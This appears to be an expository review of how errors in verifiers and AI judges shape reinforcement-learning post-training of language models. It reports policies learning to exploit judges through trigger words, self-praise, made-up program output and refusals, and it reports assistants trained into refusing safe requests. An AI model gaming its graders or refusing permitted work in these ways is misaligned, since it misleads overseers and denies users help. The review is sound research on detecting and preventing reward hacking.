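A reward that is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Right answers earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong ones earn *a*. Subtracting the group mean from both leaves their difference unchanged, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

$$\frac{(1-b) - a}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

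The standard deviation is always positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, right answers gain probability and wrong ones lose it. If J is zero, training moves the policy in no systematic direction, and if J is below zero, training makes the policy worse.

Indiscriminate leniency or harshness can't push J below zero. A verifier that ignores the answers and passes 90% of them at random has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so its J is 0. J is negative only when a verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones. Leniency or harshness can still nearly stop learning. The error rates that Sun and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-30B give a J of 0.46 on all their recorded runs and 0.003 on the hard ones. For GPT-4o, J falls from 0.66 to 0.08.

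In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, with large groups and small steps, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ makes learning slow on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A policy that never produces a right answer can't learn to do so this way, however good the verifier is. As long as J is positive and the policy sometimes succeeds, *p* keeps falling towards zero. Noise then affects the speed of learning but not its destination, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate".

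They estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. A more exact figure depends on σ, and therefore on whether the verifier is lenient or strict. The table compares the gap J/σ for a perfect verifier and two verifiers with a J of 0.5. The lenient one accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and the strict one has these rates reversed.

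| Share of answers that are wrong | Perfect verifier | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

When 90% of the answers are wrong, the lenient verifier passes 45% of all answers, and a fifth of those are right. The strict verifier passes 15%, and two fifths of those are right. A pass from the strict verifier is rarer and more informative, so it produces a larger advantage. When 10% of the answers are wrong, the strict verifier fails many right answers, so a fail from the lenient verifier is more informative. Strictness therefore speeds up learning on prompts the policy mostly fails, and leniency does so on prompts it mostly solves.

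The difference is greatest at the end of training. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, doubling the training time eventually cuts the model's remaining error to a quarter. If it rejects right answers at any constant rate, doubling the time only halves the error. By then, most of the answers such a verifier rejects are right.

### Testing the theory

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They checked each program with tests, then randomly flipped the verdicts at fixed rates. Each run covered 10,239 problems twice, used groups of eight and had no KL penalty. The figures below are averages over five runs, measured on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these.

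| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted directions. Training with a positive J helped, training with a J of zero did almost nothing, and training with a negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. That last effect was larger than the theory predicts, since a J of −0.1 should have caused only a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which ran past the length limit and received a reward of zero even when they might have been right. These rejections would have pushed J down further.

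At a J of 0.3, false rejections did less damage than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues link this to their result about the end of training, but that result favours the lenient verifier, which makes no false rejections and did worse here. The early phase of training explains the experiment better. On a prompt where 12.8% of answers are right, J/σ is 1.56 for the strict verifier and 0.68 for the lenient one, but these values assume very large groups. The strict verifier would pass under 4% of answers, so about 73% of its groups of eight would contain no pass. Allowing for this reduces the values to about 0.75 and 0.60, which is more in line with the modest difference in the results.

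A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one type of verifier error at a time, using three runs per setting. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean verdicts. It fell to 47.8% when the verifier rejected 10% of right answers and to 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones, although J was 0.9 in both cases. Clean runs had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the loss from false rejections is hard to distinguish from chance, while the loss from false acceptances is clearer.

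Outside such experiments, verifiers' errors aren't random flips. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real test suites that were too lenient but still had a positive J. Wrong programs that passed the tests became less common in one of the three model families, as the theory predicts. In the other two their share stayed flat, and a run twice as long gave the same result. Training therefore didn't amplify the errors, but it didn't reliably remove them either.

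In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran the most detailed comparison of the two error rates. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, and measured the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 validation problems. They paired each of five false-rejection rates with each of five false-acceptance rates, all from 5% to 50%. The best score in each run ranged from 0.781, when both rates were 50%, to 0.906. Training without these errors reached 0.900.

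In the grid, 50% false rejections with 5% false acceptances gave 0.896, and the reverse gave 0.878. Across the ten pairs of settings with the two rates swapped, the run with more false rejections did better in six, worse in three, and tied in one. Yet because of how they generated the errors, Plesner and colleagues conclude that the grid does not show that either type of error is generally worse.

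For each group of answers, their software made two independent random draws. One determined whether to turn every passed test into a failure, and the other whether to turn every failed test into a pass. If exactly one change occurred, all answers received the same score and the advantages were zero. If both occurred, every test result flipped and the advantages changed sign. The probabilities of these outcomes stay the same when the two rates are swapped, so the experiment could not have shown whether the two kinds of error have different effects. The differences within pairs, up to 0.026, give a rough idea of how much single runs vary by chance.

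In the worst corner of the grid, where both rates are 50% and J is zero, the score still rose from 0.487 before training to 0.781. The verifier still penalised answers that lacked a properly marked block of code, and the noise did not affect this penalty. The model could therefore learn to format and finish its answers even when the test results carried no information. The score is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many checkpoints. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advising developers to put precision first, which means avoiding false acceptances, but its current version contains no such advice.

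### When slower also means worse

The theory's prediction that noise only slows learning assumes unlimited training. Real runs stop at a fixed budget, so slower learning means a worse final model. When Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, the run with a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the clean one. Accuracy was still improving, and they leave open whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

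A KL penalty lowers the final accuracy even with unlimited training. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed reference policy, random errors lead to a strictly lower final accuracy. In their analysis, the share *s* of right answers settles where

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_{\text{ref}}}{1-s_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{\,J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

with σ measured at that point. Suppose the reference policy is right 30% of the time and β is 2. A perfect verifier brings the policy to 54%, but both the lenient and the strict verifier with a J of 0.5 bring it only to about 42%. A constant offset has no effect on this balance, whereas constant error rates do because they shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. The penalty then has less to overcome. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that the penalty protects against a misleading verifier. If J is negative, the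 policy settles below the reference policy's accuracy but doesn't collapse completely. All this assumes a fixed reference; if developers update it every round, the changes can compound.

The damage from a given error rate can also depend on how the errors fall within groups. Plesner and colleagues corrupted 10% of the verdicts in two ways. Flipping every verdict in 10% of the groups gave an average best score of 0.891, close to the clean 0.900, while flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual answers gave 0.864. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so the average update still points in the right direction at 80% of its normal size, which is again J. Flipping individual answers mixes up the ranking within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation then distorts the advantages further. At higher rates, whole-group flips did harm too, with the best score falling to 0.880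 at 30% and 0.817 at 40%.

The same amount of noise harms some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although its J of 0.4 was twice Qwen's. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and task. Those runs combined a fixed budget with a KL penalty and left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so some of the damage came from the training setup.

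Real judges also make errors that are less evenly spread than random flips. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score later fell while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one's approvals were less reliable. There was only one run per judge, and the two judges graded different policies, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The pattern resembles what Egashira and colleagues found when they controlled the errors directly. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning, whereas false acceptances tied to a feature of the answer could stop progress or reverse it.

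## Errors that the policy can learn to trigger or avoid

Random errors affect the same share of answers throughout training, because they don't depend on anything in the answer. When an error depends on a feature of the answer, such as a word or a layout, training changes how often that feature appears, which changes the critic's error rate even if the critic stays the same. The critic's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do.

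### How training moves an error rate

Suppose a policy gets 20% of its problems right and starts 5% of its answers, right and wrong alike, with the word "Certainly". The verifier passes every right answer and any answer that contains that word. Out of 100 answers, it passes the 20 right ones and 4 of the 80 wrong ones. Its false-acceptance rate is 5% and its Youden's J is 0.95, which looks excellent.

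Suppose training only moves probability from failing answers to passing ones. Training ends when every answer passes, with right and wrong answers still in the ratio of 20 to 4. The policy is then right 83% of the time, and every wrong answer contains "Certainly". The false-acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 100%, and J has fallen to zero. On harder problems, where the policy starts out right 2% of the time, the same verifier passes 2 right answers for every 4.9 wrong ones, and the final accuracy is 29%.

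False rejections, by contrast, become less common during training. Suppose the policy again starts with 20% of its answers right, and a different verifier passes no wrong answers but rejects the 80% of right answers that use a certain layout. At first only 4 answers in 100 pass, all of them right. By the end of training, the policy is always right and never uses the layout, so the false-rejection rate has fallen from 80% to zero.

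*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure some feature of a response, let *T* be the policy's average level of that feature, and let ω be the factor by which one update multiplies the response's probability. If each response's own *s* is fixed, then

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

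In the "Certainly" example, an update that multiplies the odds of a passing answer by *e* raises the word's share from 5% to 9.6%. The equation also implies that a feature can spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons.

Real training does more than change the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. A language model generalises from one answer to others, and it may learn to start with a particular word much faster than it improves at arithmetic. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which errors come to dominate.

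### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues compared random and selective errors on the decimal sums described in the previous section. A program generates these problems with their answers, so they could track the policy's true accuracy alongside the faulty verifier's score. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two base models that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with a correct verifier.

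Each run had a different planted error. The table gives the share of answers that were right on 500 further problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
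| Rejects right answers that lack this bracket | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, where accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it; plateau, where it stalls at a clearly lower level; and collapse, where it falls. Like random errors, selective false rejections mostly caused delays, while the selective false acceptances in the table caused plateaus or collapse.

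The formula bracket shows why selective false rejections do so little harm. It was the most common piece of formatting in the clean runs, so a verifier that rejected it at first failed many right answers. The models dropped the bracket and then learned almost normally. But "delay" understates the harm in some of the OLMo results. After 500 steps, random false rejections at a rate of 50% had lowered this model's score by 13.5 points, and requiring the bracket had lowered it by 8.9.

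In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, yet both models recovered after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo began inserting repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its text. Neither workaround shows up as an error in the accuracy figures, though a developer who wanted readable English would not accept either model. Recovery also depends on some way around the error. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy receives no useful signal there.

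The two trigger words earned the same reward but had very different effects, because each came with a different style of answer. Rewarding "Certainly" led to answers that began with the word and mostly had sound arithmetic. Rewarding "python" led the model to write a short program and then make up the program's output, since it could not run code. For the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, one answer set up the calculation correctly and then gave −33.054. Even with 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained this way solved only 4% of the problems, compared with 86% before training, so it had lost more than consistency.

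These outcomes recurred across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and, in a shorter test, a 32-billion-parameter model. Not all of them appeared in a small Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect. With "Certainly", it leveled off much lower than the base models did, probably because it could already give many right answers without the word. Accepting near misses mostly made it collapse.

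### What makes a trigger dangerous

To explain the gap between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. Take all the answers that contain trigger *t*, call this set *S*, and average the advantages that a correct verifier would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^{*}_i$$

In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, the conditional advantage is −0.33. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in right answers.

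They then tested three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo. From 10,240 answers by the untrained model, they estimated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage. They trained a separate model for each of 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
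| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases associated with good work led to plateaus. One model, for example, increasingly used "to the result" to narrate each addition, and its arithmetic stayed mostly correct. Phrases associated with poor work either had almost no effect or ruined the model, depending on how common they were at first. The model trained on "reason step by", which occurs in the prompt, ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

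Frequency probably matters because a rare phrase is missing from most groups. If "let me verify" is spread evenly across problems, 78% of groups of four don't contain it, compared with 58% for "reason step by". The verifier judges those groups correctly, so training on them favors answers that solve the problem. A phrase that tends to come with poor work may then disappear before the model has received much reward for it.

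According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. This product is only a rough guide. For the four phrases in the table, it is +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017. The phrase at −0.008 did no visible harm, while the one at −0.017 came with near-total collapse. The two positive products came with moderate losses that barely differed, although one product was three times the other. Calculating the product also requires a developer to know the trigger in advance, and with a real verifier they rarely do.

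A trigger's effect also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" fooled the verifier only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen run began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the run was close to the clean one. One explanation is that a policy that solves 90% of its problems gets more reward from honest attempts than from a trigger that works 80% of the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a lower conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true scores and does not depend on how often the trigger works.

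Some features, such as a particular answer length, are hard for the policy to produce on demand. When the verifier accepted any answer of a certain length, the false-acceptance rate mostly stayed below 30%, and this only delayed training. Training came closer to a plateau when the accepted range was wide or lay near the length of about 300 that answers reached in clean training.

Two errors can also interact unpredictably. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rejection of English, and treated answers that met both conditions as failures. Qwen switched to Chinese, which avoided the English trigger word, and its training was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely.

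A verifier's initial error rate can mislead, and the clearest evidence comes from near misses. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one and halved its range, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The new verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers that the original did, yet it produced worse models, especially with OLMo, and its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% during training.

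Their explanation is that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards over- or underestimating. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's estimates scatter around the value it aims for with a standard deviation of 4. A verifier that accepts anything from 90 to 110 passes 99% of the estimates when the model aims at 100, so aiming at the right answer maximises reward. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 passes about 49% of the estimates and aiming at 105 passes 79%. A model that still makes small errors therefore gets more reward by aiming too high, while one that could compute the exact answer every time would gain nothing by shifting.

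### Judges with a planted preference

Language-model judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by planting one preference at a time in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a written rubric. A second judge only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature and returns 1 or 0. The policy trains on the combined score:

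$$\text{proxy score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature}$$

Both judges were copies of the same model, and the researchers recorded the two parts of the score separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). Each task had four planted preferences, for a total of eight runs. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step at which the proxy score had diverged from the clean score and the preferred feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

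The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and calculated an *odds ratio* for each feature, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 6% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.064 and 0.111, and the ratio is 0.57. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

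| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, exploitation began later when the odds ratio was lower. This fits the Price equation, since ordinary training already favours a feature that accompanies good answers, and a feature that appears more often has more chances to earn the bonus. The evidence is six runs of one small model. The two runs without exploitation used phrases of blessing on the instruction task and the fixed layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote these features too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus, so frequency may matter as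 well.

After the onset, how fast a feature spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the certain words in every attempt, phrases of blessing in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the required layout in only 66%. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly after its onset. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge.

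Self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench, even though the policy discovered it later than the other two features. Clean training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The two features discovered early left it at 43.2 and 44.4. On a separate test of instruction following, all three models trained with an exploited preference scored below the untrained one, and self-praise again did the most harm. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the worst outcomes came from triggers that accompany poor work but that the policy still learns to use.

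Outside evaluations can miss the problem if they also use a language model as the judge. On the general benchmark Arena-Hard, the model rewarded for self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same preferences that were planted in the training judge.

They also built a monitoring agent that reads only what a developer would normally have, such as the answers and their total scores. It detected exploitation in all six runs by comparing early answers with late ones. Its estimate of the onset was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and 82 steps late in the run with the layout. Simpler monitors, which examined a few answers at each of 16 steps in isolation, missed the exploitation in three runs.

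### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what a policy learns from the ordinary mistakes of real judges, which have no single planted trigger. A verifier marks whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reference judge was a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

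They first compared candidate verifiers with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy. The percentages below are shares of all verdicts, which makes them lower than the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates used elsewhere.

| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly refused, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
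| gpt-oss 120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss 20b | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five tended to be lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and gpt-oss 120b as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

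Under GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged most of the policy's newly gained credit to be wrong. Some increase might be expected in any run as the easily satisfied criteria run out, but the share showed no upward trend in the runs with gpt-oss 120b, which used the same rubrics. It stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical task with GPT-4o-mini, showed about the same increase as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

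A separate test confirmed that the policy itself had become worse under the weak medical verifier. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong verifier it kept the gain to the end. However, the panel can also make errors. On a set of human expert labels, gpt-oss 120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the low shares in its runs could leave out errors that it has in common with the panel.

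Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for the dose. In 35%, it credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the same general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss 120b, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy triggered the same kinds of mistakes more often, and a list of banned words would not catch them.

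The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In every run, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. Under the weak verifiers, this happened in mid-training, while the training score kept rising, so someone watching only the training score would have had no reason to stop.

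The strong verifier still did not improve the answers overall. The panel models chose the trained medical model's answer over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged the same pairs without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

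The rubrics are a likely explanation. In a sample of them, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and only 8.6% rewarded true claims or the absence of unwanted content. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the others, down from 51.6%. Its answers grew to 2.8 times their original length. The bias was in the rubric, which favours answers that include more, so a verifier that applies the rubric accurately will favour them too.

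Better verification reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality judged without a rubric fell by 0.95 points under the strong verifier and 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. Each setting had only one training run. The rubric's weights correlated with the drop in quality, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric to test whether the weights caused the drop.

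### When the trusted judge fails too

A natural response to such failures is to use a judge that reasons at length before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, then used the small judges to train policies and the large one to supply the gold score. Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size tested. Making these judges larger only delayed the fall in the gold score.

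The gold score kept rising when policies were trained with the best reasoning judges. But the most successful policy had learned to mislead the gold judge as well as the training judge, by mixing unfounded refusals with praise for its own responses. Liu and colleagues discovered this only by reading its answers, which also received high ratings from a different judge on a public benchmark. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the gold judge doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses.

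A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did little to predict how the policy trained against it would behave. After fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree, yet they produced very different policies. A fixed test set contains answers that existing models write, but training pushes the policy toward answers on which the judge is wrong.

### Structure and rate

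Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Training is delayed, stalls or collapses depending largely on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, and the rate then affects how much is lost. They report several cases in which policies found a weakness in the judge that nobody had planted. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the judge tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

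The error rate still matters when the policy has no trigger to exploit. One surveyed study replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers generated by a model. The drop in score, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

How far the conclusion generalises is uncertain. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models larger than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results, including those from CHERRL and from Mahmoud and colleagues, rest on single training runs or on one pairing of policy and judge. The model family may matter. In one experiment in the survey, researchers fine-tuned six models on examples that included a little cheating, then trained them with a verifier that the models could tamper with. Two Qwen models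 took up the cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

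## What an over-strict critic teaches

A critic that rejects some right answers usually only slows a policy's learning, because the policy can find other right answers that pass. The outcome is worse if every real attempt loses points while refusing, hedging or staying silent loses none, because the policy then learns to stop trying.

### When refusing scores higher than answering

A critic that marks down answers but not refusals can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a sound answer to such a request deserves 0.7 and a refusal scores 0.5. If the critic takes 0.3 off every attempt to answer, the answer gets 0.4, so the model scores higher by refusing. If the critic also took 0.3 off refusals, the refusal would get 0.2 and the answer would still score higher, as it would under any uniform deduction.

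In group-relative training, even a small excess of harshness can reverse the update completely. In a group of three such answers and one refusal, a fair critic gives the refusal an advantage of −1.73 and each answer +0.58. The harsh critic gives the refusal +1.73 and each answer −0.58, although it scores the refusal only 0.1 higher. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead, so a critic that is harsh by 0.21 produces the same update as one that is harsh by 0.5. Real answers differ in quality, which makes the switch less abrupt.

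With a KL penalty and a fixed reference policy, how often the best policy refuses depends on how harsh the critic is. If the reference policy refuses 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under the fair critic refuses 1.5% of the time. A harshness of 0.3 raises this to 23%, and 0.5 raises it to 69%.

The policy gives up on difficult questions first. Suppose a verifier gives +1 to an answer it accepts, −1 to one it rejects and 0 to an admission of not knowing. It accepts no wrong answers but rejects a share *b* of the right ones. If the policy is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

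$$p(1-b) - pb - (1-p) = 2p(1-b) - 1$$

Answering therefore beats admitting ignorance only if

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-b)}$$

With a fair verifier, the policy should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, that threshold rises to 62.5%. If it rejects 49%, the rate Zhou and colleagues measured on the hardest quarter of their problems, the threshold is 98%, and the policy gets more reward by declining to answer almost everything it is unsure of. When a critic checks a long answer claim by claim, the policy likewise gains by leaving out uncertain claims or wording them too vaguely to be wrong.

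This incentive disappears if wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both score 0, because attempting an answer then can't lower the score. Most of the mathematics and coding experiments in the previous two sections scored answers this way, which helps explain why false rejections did limited damage there.

### Evasive and overreacting assistants

This problem appeared early in assistants trained to avoid harm, including some trained with human critics. Bai and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human feedback, that often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The workers' instructions were to choose the more harmless response, and refusing to engage does well by that standard.

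Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harm with a model's, and the resulting assistant was almost never evasive. But too much training made some replies to harmful prompts overly harsh and added stock phrases to many, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people were superior to other races, the model rejected the idea, explained why it was harmful, and then reassured the user with the phrase "worthy exactly as you are". Like refusals before them, condemnation and reassurance probably spread because they were unlikely to count against a reply when replies were compared for harm.

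Bai and colleagues tried several ways to limit this. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and drew the principle for each comparison at random from a set of 16. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it was often almost 100% confident in one response, so they also limited the preferences in its labels to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, while a 60% preference corresponds to 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. They judged most of these improvements by reading samples and give no rates of harsh or formulaic replies.

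In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a policy with a reward model that had learned from human preferences. The policy achieved a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The reward model's safety data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, because only a third of the examples for safe requests included a refusal ranked as a bad response. These safety examples made up just 1% of the reward model's data, yet they were enough to make it score refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers. Since refusals also scored high on unsafe requests, refusing everything was an easy strategy.

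The researchers corrected the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every safe request. They compared the new policy with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained with rule-based rewards. In the rule-based method, a language model estimated the probability that simple statements about a response were true, such as that it refused, apologised or judged the user. The training software added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward, with weights fitted so that a refusal ranked high for a dangerous request and low for a safe one. Human evaluators who did not know which policy had written each response found the following rates.

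| Training | Safe requests refused | Responses with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Human safety labels, corrected | 15.3% | 0% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The policy trained with the corrected human labels still refused about one safe request in seven. Rule-based rewards avoided most of these refusals but let through some disallowed content. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model reduced a smaller policy's refusals of safe requests by about 16 percentage points.

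The researchers also varied the size of the AI grader that checked the statements. The smallest grader was right on about 44% of the examples they had labelled, and the largest on about 94%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests, while their safety stayed roughly constant. With the small graders, training seems to have encouraged refusal above all else. This result links a grader's mistakes to unnecessary refusals by the policy. It is more direct evidence about AI critics than the initial failure, which came from human labels.

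Both studies used models that are far behind current ones. In a more recent experiment, by Liu and colleagues in 2026, a policy won high scores from several AI judges by mixing unfounded refusals with self-praise. Those judges were too generous to refusals rather than too harsh on answers, but either bias has the same effect in a ranking. A safety score alone can't reveal either bias. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of AI and human feedback, for example, people rated each reply as harmless or harmful, and an unnecessary refusal would normally count as harmless.

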